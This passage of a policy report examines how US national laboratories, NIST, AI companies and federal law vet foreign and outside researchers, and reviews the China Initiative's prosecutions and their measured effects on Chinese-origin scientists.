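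The bill in Harrigan (2026) would extend the ban from the three weapons laboratories to all 17, add Cuba to the list of countries, and end access that people already have. Its definitions seem broad enough to include employees and remote users. The Energy Secretary could grant waivers after consulting the department's intelligence office and a senior FBI official, and would have to tell Congress about each one within 30 days. Green-card holders would be exempt, so Wei could still go to Berkeley. The January letter requesting a ban on Chinese nationals did not mention such an exemption.

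Harrigan told the Washington Free Beacon, in *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026), that the bill would preserve access when counterintelligence professionals "determine it serves the national interest". The bill's effect would depend largely on how often and how quickly they granted these waivers. Scientists with rare skills could still gain access if a waiver took a few weeks, but a six-month wait would exclude most outside researchers in practice.

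Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the Department of Energy's laboratories during Trump's first term, argued at a Senate hearing in February 2025 that access should be refused by default, with waivers for exceptions (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). He said he had discovered on taking office that laboratory staff could legally work for China at the same time. The department had banned this, but he thought officials had since delegated too many decisions to the laboratories.

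Order 142.3C came a year after that hearing and meets some of Dabbar's objections. He had worried that a Chinese employee could recommend a group of visitors from China, and the restrictions on hosts are designed to stop this. The order also sends the most sensitive requests from countries of risk to an under secretary. But laboratories can still approve Chinese researchers in areas that the risk matrix doesn't restrict. The GATE Act would end most of this access.

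### What the department and the laboratories say

The Energy Department objected when the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimously approved a similar ban in 2024. A spokesperson said the ban "would have a significant impact on our national laboratories" (Ambrose 2024, *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia from Accessing DOE Labs*). The Biden White House also opposed the narrower ban at the weapons laboratories, arguing that existing screening already protected secrets and that a ban would hamper talks with Chinese and Russian experts on stopping the spread of weapons. Congress passed the narrower ban anyway, with exceptions for some of that work.

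In more recent testimony to the House, Jay Tilden, who headed the department's intelligence office, defended a "deliberate balance" between managing the risks of collaboration and keeping the laboratories innovative.

Four laboratory directors answered questions from Congress on 12 February 2025, a few weeks before the GATE Act was introduced. Zhang (2025) reported in *DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders* that Los Alamos had about 100 people from the four covered countries and was reducing the number before the bar took effect. Livermore had about 60 Chinese citizens without green cards, and Idaho had 50. Argonne had almost 1,000 foreign nationals, including a few hundred Chinese citizens. The current bar does not apply to Idaho or Argonne, but the GATE Act would cover both.

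Harrigan asked the directors whether they had confirmed any espionage. Thom Mason of Los Alamos said there had been cases since the Second World War, but that they generally involved classified information, which no foreign national may see. The other three reported no confirmed cases in recent history. Their answers are evidence against widespread spying at the laboratories, but the evidence is limited because the senators are worried about unclassified knowledge that a scientist could take home without anyone noticing.

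At the Senate hearing, Geraldine Richmond, who oversaw the laboratories under President Biden, said that 60% of doctoral-level computer scientists and mathematicians in the United States were born abroad. She agreed that China posed a growing threat but wanted careful screening that did not cut off foreign talent. Her figure includes people who have since become citizens, whom no version of the ban would affect. The figure is a better argument against making the laboratories unattractive to foreigners in general than against the GATE Act's list of countries.

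Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer, took a position between Dabbar's and Richmond's. She told the senators that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only help China. She suggested a kind of pre-check, in which researchers who accepted clear standards would get a faster route to collaboration. A similar system could help AI evaluators, who often need access sooner than Berkeley's 60 days allow. It would be less effective against coercion, because a scientist can accept the rules sincerely and come under pressure later.

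The senators' strongest argument is the risk of coercion. In June, Cotton and Lee wrote that Chinese law obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever they live. If that is reason enough to exclude someone, it applies to Wei as much as to a Chinese visitor without a green card, yet the GATE Act would admit her. A check of her own ties, like the one adjudicators make for a security clearance, would address the risk more directly.

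### The dispute at NIST

Order 142.3C doesn't apply to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's AI testing centre. In early 2026, a dispute arose over a reported plan to limit foreign researchers to three years at NIST. The agency denied having such a plan in March, and it is unclear whether it has since adopted a limit of this kind.

A fixed cap would be harsher in one respect than the Energy Department's time limits. Wei can apply to renew her access at Berkeley after two years and stay if she passes the checks again. Under a strict three-year cap, a researcher would have to leave even if she had passed every check. Doctoral students would be among the worst affected, since an American PhD often takes five years or more.

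A time limit would probably affect the testing centre's own staff less than visiting scientists elsewhere in NIST, since nearly all of the centre's permanent employees must already be citizens. Some of those visiting scientists may develop the measurement methods that AI evaluations rely on. An evaluator on a six-week project would never reach the limit.

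## How AI companies screen outside researchers and staff

Many outside researchers need only an account approved by the developer, so they never deal with a national laboratory or a clearance investigator. AI companies set their own rules for approving these accounts, and they check an applicant's identity, location, employer and intended use of the model. Their published conditions rarely mention citizenship, but a researcher can still lose access because of which country she lives in, which company owns her employer, or because she has no employer.

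### Countries and owners

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a list of countries where they offer their models, and all three leave out mainland China. The lists depend on the user's location rather than nationality, so a Chinese citizen in London can open an account.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, even if they operate elsewhere. Under this rule, a British evaluator at the London subsidiary of a Chinese firm would lose access through her employer, but a Chinese citizen at a London university would not be affected. The rule addresses the pressure that a parent company or its government could put on a subsidiary.

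OpenAI and Anthropic have also given researchers free credits to query their public models. The credits lower the cost of a study, but the models still refuse the same questions, so researchers who test for dangerous capabilities need a different kind of approval.

### OpenAI's cyber programme

OpenAI introduced trusted access for cybersecurity in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership scheme for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The programme, now called Daybreak, gives approved users access to models that refuse fewer security requests. It has two levels. Anyone aged 18 or over can apply for Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research.

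OpenAI requires an individual to have a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key before she can start the identity check. It then considers her identity, the risks, her intended use and her "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor probably helps established defenders more than newcomers. OpenAI doesn't list nationality as a factor, though Daybreak isn't available in every region.

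Suppose Sofia, a freelance researcher, wants to measure how well GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, can break into a practice network she built. The terms allow defensive work on systems she owns. With Blue approval from OpenAI, she would get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra would keep its standard safeguards. To test Astra with fewer refusals, she would have to join an organisation with Red approval. She could publish her results on the other two models, but she might learn little from them about what Astra can do.

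An applicant refused by OpenAI has few options. She can try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but OpenAI says its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. She therefore can't find out whether her nationality counted against her. Approved users can also lose access later. OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue after finding a technical error in its verification process, then apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, without promising to restore their access.

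### Biology access goes to institutions

OpenAI takes applications for biology access from organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of the applicant's identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must also declare that it has channels for reporting misconduct, a named person responsible for insider threats, and basic controls on insiders, including background checks "where appropriate". It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

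OpenAI leaves part of the vetting to the institution, which decides when a background check is appropriate. A drug company probably has controls for this already, but a three-person biosecurity nonprofit may have to create them, even if its researchers are just as trustworthy.

OpenAI also has a family of specialised life-sciences models, GPT-Rosalind. Organisations with a business agreement can request access, and laboratories at US universities can apply through an academic plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The academic plan's listed conditions include the university's location but not the nationality of the laboratory's members. The plan doesn't include access through the programming interface, which researchers usually need for large automated tests. A refused laboratory can follow the instructions in its decision notice and ask OpenAI support about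 the next step. Organisations that OpenAI can't admit now may be eligible later, according to its *Request access*.

In November 2024, Google DeepMind began sharing the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, with academics who requested them for non-commercial research. The company kept full discretion over each request. AlphaFold 3 is a specialised model, so this doesn't mean that the company would share the weights of Gemini.

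These programmes help researchers in only a few fields. Hurel and colleagues noted that OpenAI's cyber programme doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation. A researcher who wants deeper access to study whether a model deceives its users still needs an individual agreement with the developer.

### Fellowships and work permits

Safety fellowships pay outsiders to do research with mentors from an AI company. In January 2026 Anthropic required its fellows to have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and to stay in that country during the four-month programme. It couldn't sponsor visas, so an Indian researcher in Bangalore without such permission couldn't apply, unlike one already in London on a suitable visa. Anthropic also checked references.

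The work-permit rule also affects who later joins the staff. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time job offers.

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship in April, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. It asked for references and said it would prioritize research ability over credentials. The detailed eligibility rules are in the application form rather than the announcement. Fellows can work remotely and get credits, but they have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so the company has less reason to vet them closely.

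The table compares the conditions that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. A dash means that the published terms don't settle the point.

| Programme | Nationality | Residence | Work permit | Employer | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Not a listed condition | A region where Daybreak is available | Not needed | Not needed | Another attempt, if offered; no details of the checks |
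| Daybreak Red | Not a listed condition | A region where Daybreak is available | Not needed | An approved organisation | – |
| OpenAI biology access | Not a listed condition | – | Not needed | An organisation that does biology research | – |
| GPT-Rosalind academic plan | Not a listed condition | A laboratory at a US university | Not needed | The university | Instructions in the decision notice; support can explain the next step |
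| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | – | Berkeley or remote | – | Not needed | Can still study public models |
| Anthropic Fellows | Not a listed condition | US, Britain or Canada | Needed; no visa sponsorship | Not needed, but the work is full-time | Can still study public models |

### Matching the checks to the access

People with access to unreleased models or weights could do a company more harm than others could, and several groups have proposed stricter vetting for them. Just Security's proposal would base vetting on how much harm a person could do with their access, from status and name checks for most staff to a review of foreign contacts for people who test unreleased models.

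The few people who could move model weights or disable safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the company would weigh their answers using factors adapted from the government's clearance guidelines, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. The company would keep checking them after they started work.

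*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft written for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to resist the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they and their companies don't necessarily endorse all of it.

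The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels (SenL) by what each job lets a person access. Each level adds to the one below.

| Level | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A background disclosure modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire; at SenL-1, a new check every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same disclosure, with more frequent checks as the level rises | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
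| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Tell the company about travel; get a second person's approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5, for people who look after weights | The same interviews; a new check every 13 months | Special handling rules; restrictions after leaving the job |

The two proposals differ most in how they treat ordinary staff. Just Security's plan would check most employees' status and names. The SL5 draft would require even someone with only basic corporate access to complete a long disclosure about their past. That may be reasonable for a company whose models can automate AI research, which is the main case the draft is written for, but it would be excessive for an outsider who sends prompts to a model that is about to become public.

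The draft would also make it much harder for outsiders to study a model's internals. This research needs direct access to the weights, which the company would keep on an isolated network that researchers could reach only from inside guarded areas. Anyone below SenL-5 would need a SenL-5 escort at all times, and the company would log everything they did. A visiting researcher with a six-week project would therefore have to work on site and would take up the time of at least one of the company's most trusted employees.

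Hurel and colleagues focus on outside evaluators. Their recommendations include screening personnel to prevent model theft, vetting third parties to prevent weaponisation, and basing access on an evaluator's clearance or the scope of the test. Their table of controls doesn't specify what the screening should cover or how an evaluator could challenge a refusal.

Only a few of the roughly 50 measures in that table concern who the evaluator is. Under others, developers would limit each account to the agreed test, record sessions and make logins expire automatically. Evaluators would accept rules on storing and destroying data, and have their organisation's security assessed before getting access. The paper also recommends legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

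### When a company may prefer citizens

Section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code bans employers with four or more workers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders. A green-card holder can lose this protection by not applying for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible.

The ban does not apply where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the employer to discriminate, so a company can insist on citizenship for a job that needs a security clearance. Export rules rarely justify the same requirement, because everyone the ban protects can see export-controlled technology without a licence.

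The Justice Department told employers in April 2023 guidance that export rules don't require or allow them to limit jobs to US citizens. It advised them to keep the export check separate from the check on a worker's right to work. That month General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties. The department had found that the company combined the two checks and unnecessarily required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport.

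In an earlier case, the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 after limiting a document-review project to US citizens because the documents fell under the arms-export rules. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to consider refugees and people with asylum because of export law. It dropped the case in 2025 after the change of administration. The ban on citizenship discrimination is still law, but a company's risk of a lawsuit may depend on who runs the department.

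An AI company whose lawyers worry about deemed exports might advertise a job testing an unreleased model's cyber capabilities as "US citizens only". A green-card holder it turns away could file a charge with the Justice Department within 180 days, and the company would probably lose unless a law or government contract required a citizen. The company could lawfully say instead that the job involves export-controlled information and that some applicants may need a licence.

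An applicant on a temporary work visa has less protection, because section 1324b doesn't protect her from citizenship-status discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans national-origin discrimination by employers with 15 or more workers. If a company rejected Chinese citizens on visas but hired French ones for the same work, a rejected applicant could argue that it was really discriminating by national origin. The company might answer that a licence was much harder to get for Chinese citizens, but this would be a strong reply only if the job involved technology that required a licence.

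These laws also give companies a reason to base vetting on a person's role. Asking everyone who tests unreleased models about foreign contacts is legally safer than asking only the people with Chinese names. It may also reveal more, since a US-born engineer can have a business partner in Shanghai.

The hiring laws offer little protection to an outside researcher who only wants access to a model, because she isn't applying for a job. A separate federal law, which bans discrimination in contracts, might help her, but she would struggle to prove why a company refused her when it doesn't explain its decisions. Fellows' rights may depend on whether a court would treat them as employees.

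### The right to see the report

Most of the leading US developers have their headquarters in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, a company that hires an outside firm to investigate a job candidate must tell the candidate in writing what the investigation will cover, get the candidate's written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report.

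That right protects candidates from mistakes. An investigator might confuse a candidate with someone of the same name who once worked for a Chinese military institute. If she can read the report, she can show that she was at school at the time.

Security specialists worry about what a real spy could learn from the same document, such as which contact gave her away. Just Security cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons said the California law can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment.

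Just Security suggests that Congress could override the California procedures, and similar ones in other states, for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. That alone wouldn't keep background reports secret, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires an employer to give a candidate a copy of an outside agency's report before rejecting her based on it. Congress would have to change that rule too, and candidates for those jobs would then have no reliable way to correct an error in their reports.

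### Government help with vetting

The government could instead do the sensitive part of the check itself. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 offers AI companies help with "personnel vetting". It gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to partner with "willing" companies. That deadline passed in early October 2026, and it is unclear whether any company has received help with vetting.

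The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed that the government help the builders, operators and users of advanced AI data centres screen their personnel.

Companies have good reason to want help with vetting, because their investigators can search public records and call references but can't see intelligence files on foreign recruitment. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting has inherent limits and leave open whether it can be good enough for the threat they describe. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information, or new legal powers.

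The memorandum doesn't explain how vetting assistance would work. In the version Just Security outlines, the government would keep the sensitive information and send the company a recommendation about access. Suppose a company wants to let Mei, a Chinese-born engineer, work with model weights. It sends her details to an agency, which searches its files and advises against giving her access. The company learns the recommendation but perhaps not the reason, and Mei might learn only that she didn't get the role.

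If the agency had confused Mei with someone else, neither she nor the company could correct the mistake. If it had found real evidence that a foreign service was recruiting her, secrecy would protect the source and the company would have avoided a serious risk. Outsiders could not tell the two cases apart. People who are refused a security clearance receive reasons and can appeal, but the memorandum gives Mei neither right.

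The help could also benefit foreign researchers. A company that knows nothing about an engineer's ties may reject her because of her passport, whereas an agency with better information could report that it has no concerns. The benefit depends on whether agencies will give clear, favourable answers about people from China. An agency that fears blame for a later leak might advise against anyone it is unsure about.

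The company would still formally make the decision, but an executive would need courage to give someone access to the weights after an intelligence agency had advised against it. If the model later leaked, investigators would ask about the warning first. Some of the agencies giving the advice are also potential customers, and the June order on Anthropic's models reminded developers what the government can do when it is unhappy. Security agencies could therefore gain something close to a veto over private-sector jobs without issuing an order that anyone could challenge.

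NSPM-11 doesn't say whether "personnel" includes outside evaluators. If it does, an error in one file could cost an independent researcher access to several companies' models, since each company might ask the same agency. The memorandum states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The researcher would have to persuade a company to question the agency's advice, and might not know that the company had received any.

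## The China Initiative and its measured effects on researchers

Most of the AI screens described so far are too new for anyone to have measured their effects on researchers. The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is older and better studied. It relied on criminal charges, not access rules, but many of the charges concerned topics that vetting forms also cover, such as jobs in China, Chinese funding and ties to Chinese universities.

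### From spies to grant forms

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the programme by saying "enough is enough", as Thorp (2022) recalls in *The China Initiative must end*. Sessions wanted prosecutors to pursue economic espionage, hacking and trade secret theft, and he said the threat extended to "universities and research institutions". One goal was a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", people who aren't professional spies but pass technology to a foreign government. The Justice Department gave researchers in laboratories and universities as examples.

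Espionage is hard to prove against a professor, partly because university scientists publish most of what they find. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese ties from the agencies that funded them. In these "research integrity" cases, prosecutors usually argued that the professor had committed fraud, because the agency might have refused the grant if it had known about the tie. A professor could face prison for leaving a tie off a form, even if no one alleged that she had given China a secret. Reporters at MIT Technology Review found no such cases among those announced in 2018, but 16 among the 31 announced in 2020.

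The same reporters built the most complete public database of the programme. By December 2021 they had found at least 150 defendants in 77 cases, about 75% of which had not led to a conviction (The Daily Northwestern, 2025). That figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, out of reach of American courts. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets.

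The Justice Department gave the reporters much smaller numbers. It said that since November 2018 it had brought or resolved nine prosecutions for economic espionage and seven for trade-secret theft linked to China, along with 12 matters involving fraud on universities or funding agencies. The reporters counted 23 research integrity cases.

The totals differ mainly because the department never published a definition of a China Initiative case. The reporters worked from its press announcements, court records and interviews. Two days after they asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from the list on its website, including some whose prosecutions had failed. Its three categories also leave out much of what the database covers, such as hacking and export violations.

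WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists* notes that about 90% of the cases involved people of Chinese descent. This doesn't prove that investigators singled people out by ethnicity, since the programme was looking for ties to China, which Chinese-born scientists are more likely to have. A fair test would compare them with other scientists who had failed to report similar ties.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) says that the programme openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen. This is a different count from the 150 defendants in the database, who include hackers, business people and others who never worked at a university.

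### Four professors

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic in the programme to go to trial, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a part-time post at a Beijing university from NASA, which is barred from funding joint work with Chinese institutions. At the trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information to put Hu on a no-fly list. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every count because the government had not shown that he meant to defraud NASA. The university later gave him his job back.

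Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on 14 January 2021, but his case never went to trial. Prosecutors said he had received $19 million from the Energy Department and other agencies without disclosing several roles with Chinese organizations. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) lists these roles as overseas expert for the Chinese government, adviser to a university in Shenzhen and to China's scholarship council, grant reviewer, and "strategic scientist" for a Chinese-owned company.

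More than 200 MIT faculty members signed a letter defending Chen, and MIT paid his legal costs, The Wire China reports. Energy Department officials then told prosecutors that Chen hadn't been obliged to disclose the ties. The prosecutors asked for the case to be dismissed, and a judge dismissed all charges on 20 January 2022. By then Chen's laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed.

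Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, needed almost five years to clear his name. The government charged him in August 2019 with concealing a job at Fuzhou University in China. In April 2022 a jury convicted him on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions that September, finding no evidence that Tao had cheated the funding agencies out of anything. In January 2023 the judge sentenced him to time served. The false-statement conviction rested on a conflict-of-interest form he had given his university. An appeals court overturned that conviction in July 2024 because the form could not have influenced any agency decision about his grants.

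The government's case against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist and leading nanoscientist, was stronger. Lieber had a contract for up to $50,000 a month with a university in Wuhan. He lied to federal investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme and left income off his tax returns. A jury convicted him of six felonies in December 2021. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and restitution to the tax authorities. Prosecutors never accused him of giving away secrets. In 2025 he took a full-time post at a Tsinghua University campus in Shenzhen.

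Prosecutors could prove that Lieber had lied in answer to direct questions. In the other three cases, they relied on what the professors had left off their forms, and could show neither that the omissions were deliberate fraud nor that they mattered to the agency. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) quotes Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, who wanted the Justice Department to handle research integrity separately from espionage. She thought even Lieber's case was a matter of research integrity.

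### Why the department stopped

Matthew Olsen, who headed the Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022 after a review. He said he had found no sign that prosecutors had acted out of bias, but that grouping the cases under China's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department used a lower standard for prosecuting people with Chinese ties. ASEE Prism (2022), an engineering education magazine, reported that the programme had become so unpopular that prosecutors in two cases tried to bar any mention of it in court, fearing it would make jurors sympathise with the accused.

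The department returned to its original focus on espionage and trade secrets, as part of a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. Olsen's division would supervise academic cases more closely and ask whether there was evidence of intent, whether national security was at stake, and whether a civil or administrative penalty would be enough. Existing prosecutions continued, so Tao's trial began a month after the programme officially ended.

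### The NIH letters

Far more scientists lost work through a parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to American universities about undisclosed foreign funding and influence. The NIH then sent universities the names of scientists whose grant reports didn't seem to match their foreign activities, and the universities had to investigate their own staff.

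*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the NIH's inquiries had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90% of the inquiries involved money or activities in China. Prosecutions were rare, but a university could dismiss someone without proving a crime. *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of 246 scientists had lost their jobs. It also reported that universities had found some evidence for the NIH's suspicions in all but 14 cases, so most of these scientists had probably broken a disclosure rule. Breaking a rule may not have justified ending a career, especially where a university had long encouraged the collaboration.

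In 2024 Collins's successor, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers, who "may feel targeted and alienated". *Pandora's Box*, a column in a medical journal, reports that she promised to work with universities to repair relations, and that some scientists were unconvinced.

### Fear and departures

In a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Xie and colleagues tried to measure how Chinese-origin scientists felt and whether they left. To measure how they felt, the researchers used an Asian American Scholar Forum survey of 1,304 people at American universities, conducted from December 2021 to March 2022.

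Among respondents who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Of all respondents, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country, although 89% still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. The most quoted figure, that 72% did not feel safe, combines the 51% who felt unsafe with the 21% who weren't sure.

The survey probably exaggerates these fears, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. The forum was founded in response to Chen's arrest and sent its invitations through Chinese American professional associations. Scientists affected by the programme were more likely to reply, and they knew the survey's purpose. Two surveys from the summer of 2021 provide a partial check.

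| | Scholar Forum | University of Michigan | University of Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,304 | 295 | 1,060 with Chinese surnames |
| Response rate | Unknown | 32% | 6.8% for the whole survey |
| Safety | 51% felt unsafe, 21% unsure | 59% felt unsafe, 12% unsure | 51% feared US government surveillance |
| Had considered avoiding federal grants | 34% of all respondents | 28% | – |
| Had thought about moving to Asia | 46–47% | 32% | – |
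| Had thought about moving elsewhere abroad | 46–47% | 26% | – |

All three surveys had similar findings on safety, so the fear was probably widespread. Their findings on leaving are less consistent. The Michigan team had the highest response rate and found much less interest in moving, though it surveyed members of faculty associations at only five universities. The Arizona team asked a different question, and 42% of its Chinese respondents said investigations had affected their plans to stay.

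The surveys also cannot separate the programme's effects from those of other causes. Among scientists in the forum's survey who felt unsafe, 67% blamed government investigations and 65% blamed anti-Asian violence. The survey took place during a pandemic, and 83% of all respondents said they had been insulted outside work at least once in a year.

To measure departures, Xie and colleagues searched a database of more than 200 million papers for people with Chinese surnames who had first published from an American institution and later published only from a Chinese one. They concluded that moves to China accelerated after 2018, but their yearly counts support a weaker claim.

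| Moves from the US to China | 2013 | 2018 | 2021 | Yearly growth, 2013–18 | Yearly growth, 2018–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 97 | 196 | 298 | 15.1% | 15.0% |
| All fields | 589 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 12.5% | 11.9% |

More people left each year, but the percentage growth was no faster under the China Initiative than before it. The count is also not adjusted for the number of Chinese scientists working in the United States, and a larger group will produce more departures even if each member is no more likely to leave. A move is counted only when the scientist publishes from China, perhaps a year or two after deciding to leave. These data therefore don't establish that the programme increased departures, although it may have kept them rising when they would otherwise have levelled off.

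Most Chinese scientists who train in the United States still stay there. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that more than nine in ten of those who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later, and that the rate for recent graduates was about 83% in 2023. The centre adds that China has run programmes since 2006 to recruit its scientists back.

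### Fewer citations

Jia and colleagues asked whether scientists who stayed became less productive. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with other foreign partners. If the investigations did harm, the first group should have become less productive relative to the second after 2018.

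Recent papers have fewer citations because other scientists have had less time to cite them, so the relevant measure is the difference between the two groups' declines. On a logarithmic scale, average citations fell by 0.87 for the comparison group and by 0.96 for scientists with Chinese partners, a gap that corresponds to a relative loss of about 9%. After adjusting for ethnicity and each scientist's earlier record, Jia and colleagues put the loss at 10.5%. The estimate is 18% without those adjustments and about 8% with another standard statistical model, so the existence of a loss is more certain than its size.

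The number of papers hardly changed. Publications in the main medical database fell by about 2%, and those outside it rose slightly. Scientists with Chinese partners did not make up for the loss by working more with other countries. The decline in citations was no larger at universities with known investigations than elsewhere. The decline therefore seems to have spread well beyond the people the NIH named.

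Twelve interviews with scientists help explain why. Two of the scientists had lost their NIH funding for several years. Others were not involved in any investigation but avoided new projects with China because a reporting mistake could bring intense scrutiny. They lost access to Chinese laboratories, equipment and students, and some had to change their research topics.

This is the best evidence that suspicion of foreign ties affects research, but Jia and colleagues can't tell whether citations fell because the work got worse or because other people cited it less regardless of its quality. The second explanation is plausible because scientists in China began citing American research much less during these years. American researchers with Chinese collaborators presumably had more readers in China, so this change would have reduced their citations more.

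Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors*, used the Scopus publication database to follow researchers in China who had worked with Americans before the programme began. The average quality of these researchers' papers and co-authors fell afterwards, and they worked less with Americans and did more basic research. A supporter of the programme could call that a success, since one aim was to stop China benefiting from American science. But Jia and colleagues found that output grew more slowly in both countries in the fields where American scientists lost the most citations.

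### The pandemic, visas and China's pull

Covid closed borders and laboratories in the middle of the period that all these studies cover. Jia and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the pandemic explains their results. The gap between the groups they compared began to narrow in 2019, before the pandemic. Leaving out papers about Covid made no difference. The losses were also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on Chinese partners, as one would expect if the investigations caused them.

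The third answer is the most convincing, though China's long border closure would also have hurt fields with many Chinese partners. The first answer is weaker than it looks, because a paper from 2019 received many of its citations in 2020 and later.

The effects of visa policy are harder to separate from those of the programme. In mid-2018 the State Department began to limit some Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields to one-year visas, and in May 2020 President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students with links to institutions that support China's military. Both measures discouraged newcomers. They affected professors already settled in the United States less directly, by reducing the number of students who could come to work for them.

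Between 2016 and 2019, before Covid, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to attend an American PhD programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay in the US after graduating. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country. Neither the pandemic nor China's efforts to bring its scientists home can explain this. Visa limits, the China Initiative and the general political mood are still possible explanations, but the first two started within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

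The Australian think tank ASPI reports in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* that collaboration between the United States and China in technical fields peaked in 2019, and it attributes the fall partly to security policies like the China Initiative. American policy towards China after 2018 reduced joint research and deterred some scientists, but nobody has worked out how much of this the prosecutions caused.

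### Defenders and critics

Defenders of the programme say honest disclosure matters even when no secret is at stake. Allison Lerner, a former inspector general of the National Science Foundation, told The Daily Northwestern that failing to disclose was more than a paperwork problem. An agency that doesn't know about a scientist's second job can't judge whether she has time for the project, or whether a foreign government is already paying for it.

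Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican who wants to revive the programme, told the House in September 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party was "the single greatest threat to the American people", and cited warnings by Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director (Congressional Record, 2024).

The strongest insider criticism came from Andrew Lelling, who had brought the cases against Chen and Lieber as US attorney in Boston. In December 2021, after leaving office, he wrote that the programme had "drifted" and that the department should revamp it to avoid needlessly discouraging scientific collaboration. He still thought prosecutors should pursue espionage.

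Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that there was very little, if any, evidence that trade secrets had reached China early, and that the China Initiative's results did not justify the "heartache and expense". After the charges against Chen were dropped, the National Academies noted that the initiative's cases had increasingly focused on research integrity allegations against academics. The Union of Concerned Scientists made a similar point.

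Thorp's point is hard to rebut with the academic cases. It is less decisive for the whole programme, which included some clear convictions for stealing technology from companies. A prosecutor could also argue that counting convictions leaves out the thefts that fear of prosecution prevented. But that fear also stopped lawful research, and although critics have tried to measure that harm, the department never published an estimate of the benefit.

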